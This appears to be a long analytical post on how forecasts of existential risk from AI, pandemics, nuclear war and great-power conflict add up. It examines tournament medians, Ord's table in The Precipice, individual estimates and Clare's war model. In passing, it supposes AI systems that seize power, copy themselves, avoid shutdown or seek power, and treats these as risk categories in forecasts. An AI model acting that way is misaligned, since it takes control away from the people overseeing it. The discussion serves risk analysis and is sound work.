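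The median forecasts for individual causes can differ in sum from the median forecast for the total, even when no causes overlap or are missing and every forecaster is consistent. For example, three forecasters might consider only AI and nuclear weapons, and treat the two as mutually exclusive.

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Second | 2% | 8% | 10% |
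| Third | 9% | 4% | 13% |
| **Median** | 2% | 4% | 10% |

The medians for the causes add up to 6%, four percentage points less than the median total. If the second and third forecasters swapped their nuclear forecasts, the totals would be 2%, 6% and 17%, and the medians for the causes would add up to the median total. All three forecasters would then rank in the same order on both causes, so the same person would have the median forecast for each cause and the median total.

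The actual forecasts were closer to the second case. Participants who gave a higher risk for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes the correlation as high. This correlation makes it somewhat less likely that the medians explain the whole gap. But as in Clarke and colleagues' survey, a correlation between people's opinions does not show that anyone thought one disaster would make another more likely.

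The medians are also sensitive to who answers. The median forecast of extinction from AI was 0.38% among all 88 superforecasters who gave one, but 0.225% among the 78 who appear in the institute's comparison with its later survey. Dropping ten people lowered the AI median by about 0.16 percentage points, a third of the whole sum for extinction. The pathogen forecasts come from that later survey, so the sum combines answers from slightly different groups.

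Individual answers would be far more informative. A consistent forecaster's total cannot be lower than their largest forecast for a single cause, and if it is higher than the sum of those forecasts, they must have other causes in mind. An analyst could count how many people broke the first rule and then ask the rest what else they had included. Participants have recalled some inconsistencies, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Many participants probably gave some of the relevant questions little thought, because the tournament had 59 questions and its organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned ones.

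### Extinction if AGI arrives

The later survey shows how easily a part can be confused with a total. The institute asked participants to assume that AGI would arise by 2070 and estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100. The medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. Hadshar compares these totals with the same people's forecasts for extinction caused by AI, which were 0.225% and 2%, and concludes that superforecasters' estimate of the risk more than quadruples when they assume AGI.

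But the question about AGI did not specify AI as the cause of extinction, so the comparable tournament figures are the forecasts for extinction from any cause, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. On that comparison, assuming AGI by 2070 made no difference to the forecasts. This would be odd, since superforecasters thought AI was by far the most likely of the named causes. It would make sense if they were already almost certain of AGI by 2070, or if most respondents thought the question was about extinction from AI.

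The second explanation has a testable implication. The probability of extinction from AI must be at least the probability of AGI by 2070 times the probability of extinction from AI given AGI. If the overall extinction probability is 0.225% and the probability given AGI is 1%, the chance of AGI by 2070 can be no higher than 22.5%. The experts' figures of 2% and 6% put the limit at a third. These limits are rough because the figures are medians, but a reader can compare them with the same groups' forecasts for when AGI will arrive.

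### An older survey with a total of 19%

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. They asked for the probability that each of several causes would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone by 2100. They also asked for the overall probability of extinction by then, and the median answer was 19%.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median |
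|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| All wars | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |
| **Sum** | 17.6% |

The stated total is again higher than the sum, but two of the causes listed here overlap by definition, because wars include nuclear wars. Leaving out the separate nuclear row lowers the sum to 16.6%, or 15.6% if the remaining causes are independent. Whether other causes overlap depends on what respondents imagined. For example, a superintelligent system that killed everyone with nanotechnology weapons would belong in both of the top two rows. If every extinction by nanotechnology weapons happened this way, the sum would fall another five points to 11.6%, more than seven points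 below the total.

A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results* pointed out that the AI row covers only extinction caused by superintelligent AI by 2100, but doubted that this excluded most of the AI risk that respondents had in mind. A terrorist attack using a pathogen designed with a less capable system would fall under engineered pandemics.

For superintelligent AI, the median estimate was 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction, so respondents seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. For nuclear wars, the medians were 10% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. If a war started with nuclear weapons and ended with a superintelligent system in control, the odds of extinction would therefore depend heavily on whether a respondent counted it under nuclear war or AI.

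### Multiplying a total by a share

In a series of questions named after Ragnarök on the forecasting site Metaculus, users forecast whether a global catastrophe will occur and, if one does, whether its cause will be "an artificial intelligence failure-mode". Multiplying the two forecasts gives one estimate of the risk from AI, as with the shares in Clarke and colleagues' survey. The forecast for AI's share was 27% in late October 2025. If the total risk were, hypothetically, 15%, the risk from AI would be about 4%. But users forecast each cause in a separate question, so the shares for AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes don't have to add up to 100%.

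The phrase "failure-mode" also leaves it unclear how to count misuse. An AI system that helps a terrorist design a pathogen has worked as its user wanted, so a forecaster could reasonably put that catastrophe under pandemics. AI's share of the total can also change when the danger from AI does not. If the total is 15% and AI's share is 27%, other causes make up about 11 points. If a treaty halved the risk from those causes, the total would fall to 9.5% and AI's share would rise to about 43%.

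Metaculus users also forecast the risk from AI directly. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the same threshold for extinction as the tournament. In late October 2025, the forecast from 76 users was 2%, about five times the superforecasters' median in 2022 and somewhat below the AI experts' 3%. Comparing this forecast with the 27% would not show whether Metaculus users are consistent, because most global catastrophes would leave far more than 5,000 survivors.

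In the tournament, dividing the median forecast for AI catastrophe by the median total gives AI a share of 24% for superforecasters and 60% for experts. The median forecasts from the institute's 2026 panel imply 67%. All three figures are ratios of medians, and the panel's assumes rapid AI progress by 2030, so they are only a rough guide to how much of the danger each group attributes to AI. The panel's forecasts imply a larger share for AI than the superforecasters' do, but they combine misalignment, misuse and AI-related war in a single number, so we can't tell which of these accounts for the difference.

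### Two groups who disagreed about AI

Experts and superforecasters in the tournament disagreed most about AI, and in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about it. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for "cruxes". These were questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change their estimates of existential catastrophe. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

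| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics: existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned: existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 25% | 20% |

The gap was still about 20 percentage points at the end, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, so the gap does not seem to come from disagreement about whether powerful AI will exist. The groups differed much more on when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. They also disagreed about how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone and how well society would respond to the danger.

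The two groups gave similar answers when the institute asked about a broader outcome over a longer period, a thousand years. This outcome included extinction, major declines in population and very low self-reported well-being caused by AI. The sceptics' median was 30%, 250 times their earlier estimate, and the concerned group's was 40%, double its earlier estimate.

This comparison changes both the outcome and the period, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years, which suggests that the longer period was important. The wider outcome also matters for interactions, because it includes a lasting dictatorship that kept people miserable with AI surveillance, and a war that AI made far deadlier but that did not end civilisation. Someone who thinks these likely but extinction unlikely would look like a sceptic on the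 first question but not on the second. The two groups may also have reached similar totals by imagining quite different disasters. The institute says that people within each group disagreed about which AI dangers were most likely, and it leaves the effect of those different scenarios on the forecasts to future work.

The cruxes did little to explain the gap. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close the gap by only about 5%, or one of its 20 percentage points. The concerned group's most important cruxes tended to be about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power.

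Testing the cruxes one at a time may understate what they could show together. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the answers to the cruxes are probably not independent. If METR finds power-seeking, for instance, it is more likely that AI can write and deploy AI without help. The institute did not ask participants how correlated they thought the answers were, so it could not determine how their estimates would change if several cruxes came true at once. A sceptic might barely react to evidence of power-seeking in a weak system, or to a new lethal technology that only governments control, but become much more worried if they learned that a power-seeking system could use that technology.

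## What do personal estimates include?

Estimates of individual causes are easier to compare with the total when one person makes them all, because nobody has to combine medians from different groups. Ord did this in *The Precipice* (2020), giving probabilities for eleven causes of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years and a total of 1 in 6. His table has no rows for misuse or for war in general, so if his total includes those routes, they must be counted in other rows.

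### Ord's eleven entries

*The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* reproduces the entries, which appear here in order of size. "Anthropogenic" means caused by people.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
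| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Sum of the entries** | | 19.0% |
| **Total if the entries are independent** | | 17.8% |
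| **Total that Ord states** | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

The stated total is 2.3 percentage points below the sum. If the risks were independent, chance overlap would account for 1.1 of those points. The other 1.2 could mean that Ord expects the risks to occur in the same futures more often than they would by chance.

But rounding could also explain the difference. If Ord rounded to the nearest "1 in" figure, 1 in 6 could mean anything from 15.4% to 18.2%. The independence total falls inside that range, while the simple sum would round to 1 in 5. But the entries are round numbers too. If 1 in 30 means anything from 1 in 25 to 1 in 35, 1 in 50 means 1 in 45 to 1 in 55, and 1 in 10 means 1 in 9.5 to 1 in 10.5, the simple sum could be anywhere from 17.4% to 21.1%. At the low end of that range, it also rounds to 1 in 6.

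Ord discussed the table in *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, read out most of the rows, put everything else at 1 in 30 or 1 in 20, and said that the risks come to one in six "if you add all these things together". Those figures add up to 16.9% or 18.6%. Ord replied that one in six was his best guess and did not discuss the addition. He may have judged the total directly.

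### A factor of three

In the table's caption, Ord writes that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which gives a range of 3.3% to 30% for AI. If the other entries stay fixed and the risks are independent, the total ranges from 12% to 36%. The two-point difference between the sum and the stated total is much smaller than that range, so it is very weak evidence about how Ord thinks the risks are related.

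The caption applies to each entry separately, but the uncertainty in the total depends on whether the errors are correlated. Assuming independence, the total would be 47% if every entry is three times too low and 6% if every entry is three times too high. As with Carlsmith's premises, one person's optimism or pessimism could bias every entry in the same direction.

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, the researcher Michael Aird (writing as MichaelA) was surprised that Ord claimed to know even the right order of magnitude. He also noted that the uncertainty is asymmetric for the larger risks. For example, the true figure for AI could be a hundred times lower than Ord's 10%, but it can't be a hundred times higher.

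### Counting on a response

In his estimates, Ord assumes that people will take the dangers more seriously as the dangers grow. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the total risk would be about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring them. He expects humanity to halve that risk, and thinks a really determined effort could almost eliminate it.

He expects some of the motivation to come from near misses that show people what an uncontrolled version of a technology can do. This interaction lowers the total risk, since a small disaster makes a large one less likely. It also links the two largest named risks, AI and engineered pandemics. A government that recognises the danger of one may well regulate the other, so both risks would fall together.

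In a simple model of such a link, humanity either responds fully or not at all, with equal probability. A full response removes the risks, and without one every entry in the table doubles, so the average for each row is still Ord's figure. If the risks are otherwise independent, the total is 33.5% without a response and 16.8% averaged over both cases, very close to Ord's 1 in 3 and 1 in 6.

The match may be a coincidence, because Ord did not describe a model like this in the interview and rounding alone could produce the same total. Still, his figures are consistent with a strong common cause, even though the table lists each risk separately.

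The response is also the part of the estimate that later events have tested. COVID-19 reached Britain and the United States in full force just as the book came out. Almost four years later, Ord called the pandemic a warning shot in *The Precipice Revisited* and said it had produced less of a reaction than expected. Biosecurity experts had predicted a cycle of panic and neglect, but he thought there had not even been a panic. He found spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. In the model above, lowering the chance of a full response from 50% to 40% would raise the total from 16.8% to 20.1%.

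### How the book combines risks

Ord discusses how risks combine in the book's sixth chapter and in Appendix D. For independent risks the chances of survival multiply, as in the earlier calculation with three routes. Reducing a large risk by a percentage point is therefore worth more than reducing a small one by the same amount. If the chances of surviving two risks are *s*₁ and *s*₂, raising *s*₁ by a small amount *x* raises overall survival by *x* × *s*₂, so the improvement is worth more when the other risk is easier to survive. The philosopher Adam Elga and two colleagues give an extreme example, in which the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% gives 3.2%. When the researchers asked people to divide a fixed budget among several such risks, the participants spread the money too evenly,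 giving too little to the risks that were hardest to survive.

According to Elga, Ord notes in Appendix D that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. The effect is also fairly modest with Ord's own estimates, which give a 90% chance of surviving AI risk and a 96.7% chance of surviving engineered pandemics. With these figures, the gain in overall survival from removing one percentage point of AI risk is about 7% larger than the gain from removing one point of pandemic risk.

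Combining risks by multiplication also means that eliminating one lowers the total by less than the size of that risk. If the risks are independent, eliminating the 10% AI risk would lower the total from 17.8% to 8.7%. That is a drop of 9.1 points rather than 10, because some of the futures saved from AI would be lost to something else. In the two-case model the drop is 8.3 points, because the futures that AI endangers are also the ones in which humanity has failed to respond to the other risks.

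*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises *The Precipice* for putting numbers on "quasi-independent hazards". That description fits the book's table of estimates, but the book also discusses risk factors, which make existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. *A critique of The Precipice* praises this discussion, though it finds much to fault in the sixth chapter. War between great powers is one such factor. Ord thinks it contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk, but his entry for nuclear war is only 0.1%, so most of the effect of war must be in other rows if the total includes it. Some of it is probably in the row for engineered pandemics, which covers pathogens that armies develop as weapons as well as those from terrorists, cults and laboratory accidents.

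### What "unaligned" covers

The largest entry in the table is one of the hardest to interpret. It might cover any of the three kinds of AI catastrophe described earlier: systems that seize power, systems that obey a malicious operator, and systems that destabilise nuclear strategy. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists two more. A system might try to do what its operators want but make a catastrophic mistake, or it might follow the values that people believe humanity has when those are the wrong ones.

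Ord's chapter focuses on systems that seize power, which he calls the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also mentions "other threats", including the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems and a gradual shift to a future that AI systems control.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the 10% combines about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity then does not come through the transition in charge of its own future. That loss of control could be slow or sudden. The estimate does not cover a nuclear war that begins because a much weaker system has located hidden submarines, or a terrorist attack planned with today's chatbots, because neither involves a system more intelligent than humanity. A dictator who uses a superhuman system to rule forever is a borderline case, because a human is still in charge but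 humanity as a whole is not.

Catastrophes outside the 10% could still be elsewhere in the table.

| Catastrophe | Rows where it could belong |
|---|---|
| A dictator rules permanently through obedient AI | Unaligned AI, or other anthropogenic risks, which include dystopias |
| Terrorists release a pathogen designed with AI | Engineered pandemics, or unaligned AI |
| AI weakens deterrence and a nuclear war follows | Nuclear war |
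| AI, a war and a pathogen combine in a way nobody has predicted | Unforeseen anthropogenic risks, or any of the rows involved |

In a later talk, Ord discusses how language models could help people with bad intentions make and spread a pathogen, but he does so under pandemics rather than AI. If he sorted risks the same way in 2020, his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics includes some AI misuse, and his 1 in 10 for AI does not cover all the risk from AI.

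### Three readings of the 1 in 10

The three readings in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* have different consequences for the total.

On one reading, the 1 in 10 covers all five kinds of AI catastrophe, so the overall risk from AI is about 10%, including misuse. The table may also include some catastrophes twice, since an AI-designed pandemic would belong in two rows.

Another reading is that the 1 in 10 covers only some of the five and Ord considers the rest negligible, so the overall risk from AI would still be about 10%. But Ord gave stellar explosions their own row at one in a billion, and Aird thought Ord probably saw the remaining AI dangers as greater than that.

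The last possibility is that Ord considers the rest important but did not estimate them directly, in which case the overall risk from AI is higher than 10%. Aird tentatively thought that four of the five kinds might each contribute substantially, and that none of them was more important than the other three combined. He was less sure about the fifth, destabilised nuclear strategy. If Ord's 1 in 10 covers only systems that seize power, and the four kinds don't overlap, Aird's view implies that the other three add at least another 10 percentage points. AI would then account for at least 20%, and the risks in the whole table would add up to at least 29%.

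That is hard to reconcile with a stated total of 1 in 6. Some of the missing risk could be in the rows for other and unforeseen anthropogenic risks, but those add up to only 5.3% and also cover nanotechnology, extreme scientific experiments and contact with aliens. So if Ord's total is meant to include every AI catastrophe, either he thought misuse and the other kinds were much less likely than Aird did, or he had already counted them in the 1 in 10.

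### When something else comes first

An estimate of existential risk from AI also depends on what the estimator assumes about earlier disasters. Ord dates an existential catastrophe to when humanity loses its potential, even if people die much later. Humanity can lose its potential only once, so if a pandemic destroyed that potential in 2040, AI could not cause an existential catastrophe in 2060.

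If each row gives the probability that its risk is the one that ends humanity's potential, the total should be the sum of the rows, 19.0%. If each row is instead conditional on nothing else having done so first, the total should be 17.8%, for the same reason as with the conditional route estimates earlier. Ord's total is nearer to the second figure, but for the reasons above, this is weak evidence of which meaning he intended.

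Forecasters sometimes state explicitly that their estimate of AI risk assumes no other catastrophe happens before advanced AI arrives. This is a sensible way to isolate one route to catastrophe, but it leaves out an interaction, because the forecaster no longer has to consider how often another disaster would prevent advanced AI from being developed.

| | Futures | Civilisation destroyed before advanced AI | AI catastrophe later |
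|---|---|---|---|
| Major war | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Peace | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| **All** | 100 | 10 | 11 |

The probability of an AI catastrophe is 11%. Civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving until advanced AI arrives, and if it does, the probability of an AI catastrophe is 12.2% (11/90). The total risk is 21%, which is 10% for war plus 11% for AI. An analyst who adds the conditional 12.2% to the 10% for war gets 22.2%, which is too high because the 12.2% has not been multiplied by the 90% chance of surviving until then.

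Forecasters can also apply the condition too broadly. It excludes the ten futures that war destroys, but not the ten in which civilisation survives a war with damaged institutions and governments in a hurry. AI is three times as dangerous in those surviving futures as in peaceful ones. A forecaster who takes "no other catastrophe" to mean a world at peace will answer 10% instead of 12.2%. Multiplying that answer by 90% and adding the risk from war gives a total of 19%, which is two points too low because it omits the effect of war on AI risk.

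### Estimates without a table

Most people who state a probability of AI catastrophe give just one number. Aird (2020) collected many of these estimates in a database, last updated in May 2020, and recorded what each person said they were estimating. He warned that this was often unclear, and that the estimates were unlikely to be very independent because many of the estimators had seen each other's figures or talked to each other.

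Even close colleagues can disagree widely, though. William MacAskill, who helped Ord found the effective altruism movement, put existential risk from all causes in the 21st century at 1%. Ord's estimate for AI alone is ten times that, and its slightly longer period can't explain much of the difference.

In 2019, Paul Christiano estimated that the risk of failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. This figure looks the same as Ord's but measures something different. A 10% chance of losing everything would reduce the expected value by 10%, and so would a 20% chance of losing half. Christiano's narrow definition of alignment also leaves out misuse. He said of the number, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

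In 2020, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of existential catastrophe through "adversarial optimization against humans only" at about 5%. This is an estimate for the misalignment route, since it describes a system working against people. Aird took the figure from comments that Shah may not have meant very literally. Aird thought Shah had since raised it to about 9% because he had become more pessimistic about sudden jumps in AI capabilities.

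In a 2014 interview, another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, first gave humanity a two-thirds chance of surviving AI. He then gave a 50% chance for an AI that was "actually superintelligent" and 60% for AI in general. The corresponding risks are 33%, 50% and 40%. The 50% risk assumes that people build a superintelligent AI, so it is consistent with his lower figure for AI in general. Aird was unsure whether Armstrong meant extinction or existential catastrophe more broadly.

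In 2020, Buck Shlegeris put "the probability of AI-induced existential risk" at 50%. He presumably meant existential catastrophe, as Aird assumed, because a risk is already a probability. The phrase "AI-induced" could cover misalignment, misuse and a war that AI started.

James Fodor published an estimate of 0.05% over 100 years in reply to Ord. It covers one pathway by which unaligned AI could cause a catastrophe and excludes both misuse and competition between powerful AI systems. Ord's estimate, 1 in 10, is 200 times higher. If it includes misuse, Fodor's estimate covers only part of what Ord's does, but that can't explain most of the gap. Ord considered an AI system seizing control the most plausible danger, so he must have given it a good share of the 10%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about how likely that one pathway is. Fodor said that nobody should take his estimates very seriously,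 and that he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

The table lists these estimates by what they measure. "Not stated" means that the database records no period or rule.

| Estimate | Figure | Outcome and period | Kind of estimate | Misuse and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all causes | 16.7% | Existential catastrophe, 100 years | Stated total | Partly in other rows; amount unclear |
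| Ord, entries added | 19.0% | Same | Sum | Same |
| Ord, business as usual | About 33% | Same, this century | Conditional on little extra effort | Same |
| Ord, unaligned AI | 10% | Existential catastrophe, 100 years | Unclear: one route or several | Unclear |
| MacAskill, all causes | 1% | Existential catastrophe, 21st century | Stated total | Not stated |
| Christiano | About 10% | Loss of expected value; period not stated | Route | Misuse excluded |
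| Shah | About 5%, later about 9% | Existential catastrophe; period not stated | Route | Excluded unless a system works against people |
| Armstrong, AI in general | 33% or 40% | Humanity does not survive AI; period not stated | Unclear | Not stated |
| Armstrong, superintelligent AI | 50% | Same | Conditional on the type of AI | Not stated |
| Shlegeris | 50% | Existential catastrophe; period not stated | Unclear | Not stated |
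| Fodor | 0.05% | Existential catastrophe, 100 years | One pathway within a route | Misuse excluded |

The database also converts the estimates of total risk to a common period of a century and averages them. The mean is 18.2% and the median 17.6%, both close to Ord's 17%. But the inputs include Ord's own estimate, a figure of 0.2% a year that may be for global catastrophes in general, and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% chance that present-day civilisation will not survive the century, a collapse from which humanity might recover.

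## Which published estimates put a number on an interaction?

A few authors have estimated how much one danger adds to another. Ord did this for war between great powers. Other researchers have compared the risk of catastrophe with and without such a war, or the risk of an epidemic with and without more capable AI. Each estimate covers only some of the links between misalignment, misuse and conflict, and none seems to connect all three in a single calculation.

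### Pressing a button to remove war

A risk factor, as Ord uses the term, often works by making several other dangers worse. Tse (2018), in *Risks from great power conflicts*, compares war between great powers to tobacco, which can kill people in many ways. *Existential risk factor* defines the opposite, a security factor, as one that makes an existential catastrophe less likely. Ord thinks better education might be an example.

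To measure a risk factor, Ord imagines pressing a button that removes it from the coming century. The size of the factor is the resulting fall in total risk:

size of factor = total risk as things stand − total risk without the factor.

Toby Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that removing the possibility of great-power war would eliminate about a tenth of existential risk. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so it would fall by about 1.7 percentage points, from 16.7% to 15%. That reduction is about 80 times his combined estimate of the risk from supervolcanoes, natural pandemics, asteroids and exploding stars.

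Ord reached the 1.7 points by judgement. He didn't build them up from separate effects or say how he would divide them between risks. At most 0.1 points can come from his row for nuclear war. If the rest came from unaligned AI and engineered pandemics in proportion to their size, guaranteed peace would cut each of those risks by about 12%, lowering the AI risk from 10% to 8.8%.

It is also unclear whether the button removes only war itself or the fear of war too. Ord expects a safer world because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Governments that still feared a war might do neither, even if no war ever came. He attributes the risk to the "current levels of threat" of war, so his figure probably includes some effects of peacetime rivalry as well as those of fighting.

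The figure also depends on how likely war is, which can change. In 2020 Ord thought it almost unthinkable that great powers would fight each other that decade. Almost four years later, he said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war, and he expected nuclear arsenals to grow again. If the chance of war rose by half and its effects stayed the same, a factor of 1.7 points would rise to 2.5 points.

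### Why the war figure can't be added to the table

Ord's total already includes the 1.7 points. He sorts catastrophes into rows by what finally destroys humanity's potential, while the war factor covers those that would not have happened without the threat of war. If an army releases an engineered pathogen and civilisation never recovers, the catastrophe belongs in the pandemic row and also contributes to the war factor. Adding war to the table as a twelfth row would count such catastrophes twice.

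Risk factors can't be added to one another either. Ord explained that they overlap, and that he measures each one with the others left unchanged. Suppose war is necessary for catastrophe in 0.7% of futures, climate stress in another 0.2%, and both in a further 1%. Removing war would lower the total risk by 1.7 percentage points and removing climate stress would lower it by 1.2, but removing both would lower it by 1.9, not 2.9.

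The sum can also be too small. If *either* war or climate stress would be enough to cause the catastrophes in that last 1%, removing only war would lower the risk by 0.7 points and removing only climate change would lower it by 0.2, but removing both would lower it by 1.9.

Ord's rough guess is that climate change contributes between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor, compared with about 0.1% as a direct risk. He suggested that typical warming might strain governments and international institutions enough to raise the largest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. That increase would account for about 1.2 percentage points of his own estimates for those risks, slightly more than the top of his range.

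He was much more sceptical of "double catastrophes", in which two unlikely disasters have to happen together. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. For such combinations to matter, he said, one disaster would have to make the other a lot more likely.

Even a strong link may add little if the second risk is small. In one of Ord's examples, extreme climate change has a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would multiply some other risk by ten. If that other risk is natural pandemics, which he puts at 0.01%, this adds less than 0.005 percentage points. For engineered pandemics, which he puts at 3.3%, the increase would be 1.5 points. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, also concluded that a risk factor matters most when it affects the largest risks. Ord admitted that few people had tried to work out such cases and said he would welcome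 attempts to build more worrying ones.

### A model with and without a war

Ord gave one number for all the effects of war. Stephen Clare's *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, tried to separate those effects into pathways. Clare spoke to about 20 experts before posting the model, which focused on the United States, China, India and Russia. He gave a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100, and about a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War.

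More than 99% of the risk in Clare's model comes from weapons that don't exist yet, which could include military AI. He estimated this risk with two chains of conditional probabilities, one for futures with a great-power war and one for futures without one.

| Step, given the earlier ones | No great-power war | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops transformative military technology | More than 50% | More than 50% |
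| Someone deploys it | 5% to 30% | 30% to 70% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 0.1% to 15% | 0.5% to 25% |

The second and third steps contain the interaction. Militaries under stress or close to defeat may use weapons they have not fully tested, and the weapons may behave differently on the battlefield. Clare also expects militaries to use the weapons more widely in wartime, which would make a catastrophe more likely once deployment begins. The wartime deployment in the first section would follow this pathway. Deployment could still happen without a war, for example through accidents.

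For one pass through the model, take the middle of each range and use 75% for the first step.

- With a war, the probability of catastrophe is 75% × 50% × 12.75%, or 4.8%.
- Without a war, it is 75% × 17.5% × 7.55%, or 1.0%.
- Averaged over both, it is 35% × 4.8% + 65% × 1.0%, or 2.3%.

Clare estimates a 1% to 2% chance of existential disaster due to great-power war by 2100. The 2.3% is slightly higher because it also includes catastrophes in peaceful futures. Futures with a war contribute 1.7 of the 2.3 points. Some of those would have ended in catastrophe even in peacetime, so preventing every war would lower the total by 1.3 points, to 1.0%. Ord's 1.7 points should be compared with this 1.3-point reduction, since both measure how much risk would disappear without war.

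Clare noted that his result agrees well with Ord's. This agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because Clare knew Ord's figure and his ranges are wide enough to produce quite different answers. His range for catastrophe without a war runs from 0.1% to 15%. Using the geometric mean instead of the ordinary midpoint in the last step of both chains lowers the total from 2.3% to 0.6%. Clare expected some of his probabilities to change by a factor of ten with more research.

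### What the model leaves out

The other pathways in the model add very little. Clare put the chance that a war leads to a permanent global dictatorship at about 1 in 10,000, multiplying a 1% chance of a global totalitarian takeover by a 1% chance that it becomes impossible to reverse. He gave a similarly low figure for a war that leaves humanity too weak to survive a second disaster, because he expected civilisation to recover fairly quickly.

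A commenter on the post challenged this last estimate, arguing that even a recovery of only about 100 years might include events that matter enormously for the long-term future, and that a damaged society could handle them worse. Clare replied that he had assumed such events would not happen until civilisation had recovered, and agreed that this was questionable. The assumption matters for AI because developers might build very capable systems while governments were still recovering from a war. The model has no separate pathway for this.

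Clare also left out international tension that never leads to war, because he was too uncertain whether it would raise or lower the risk overall. Tension could make it harder for countries to cooperate against other risks and speed up the development of dangerous weapons. But it could also encourage countries to develop defences, and countries that don't cooperate may avoid all making the same mistake. So the model excludes at least part of what Ord's button may remove, and including that part could raise or lower the estimate.

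Several of the academics Clare consulted disliked the model, and he accepted some of their criticisms, including that it is probably missing feedback loops. New weapons can raise or lower tension between countries and so change the chance of war, but in the calculation above that chance stays at 35% whether or not anyone invents the weapons. If a country attacked because it feared a rival's new military AI, the invention would be a cause of the war, but the model includes only the effect of war on deployment.

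The experts also pointed out that states outside the great powers, which the model omits, may develop weapons of mass destruction or start regional conflicts that spread. Clare thought most of the danger came from the great powers themselves. He called AI's share of the risk a key open question, so his 1% to 2% can't be read as an estimate of how much war adds to the risk of misalignment.

### A later estimate of a narrower risk

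Clare later estimated, in 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, that the chance of a great-power war before 2050 was about one in three, close to the 35% he had earlier given for the whole period to 2100. He put the chance of a war this century that seriously damages the long-term future at between 0.05% and 2%. The bottom of this range is far lower than his earlier estimate of 1%, although he now thought war was more likely.

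The estimates aren't directly comparable, because the new one covers only catastrophes that a war causes directly. Clare said it excludes the possibility that conflict disrupts international coordination and so makes someone more likely to deploy a catastrophically dangerous AI system by accident. The new estimate therefore treats conflict as one route to catastrophe, while Ord's 1.7 points measure the effect of war on the risk from all routes.

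The low end of the range also depends on an assumption about overlap. Clare started with a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons over the next century and guessed that half of it came through a major conflict. He then assumed that five kinds of risk (conventional war, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and future weapons) each contribute about 0.005% and are roughly mutually exclusive. Adding them gives 0.025% for extinction, and doubling that to allow for other lasting damage gives the low end of 0.05%. A catastrophe that two of the five could cause only in combination would need its own term in the sum.

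For the high end, Clare started from a statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, fitted to wars since 1816. In that model, each war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction, or about 1.5% over 50 wars. Clare thought this was too high and settled on 1%, which he again doubled. The data include how many soldiers died in each war, but not the war's effect on the risk from other technologies.

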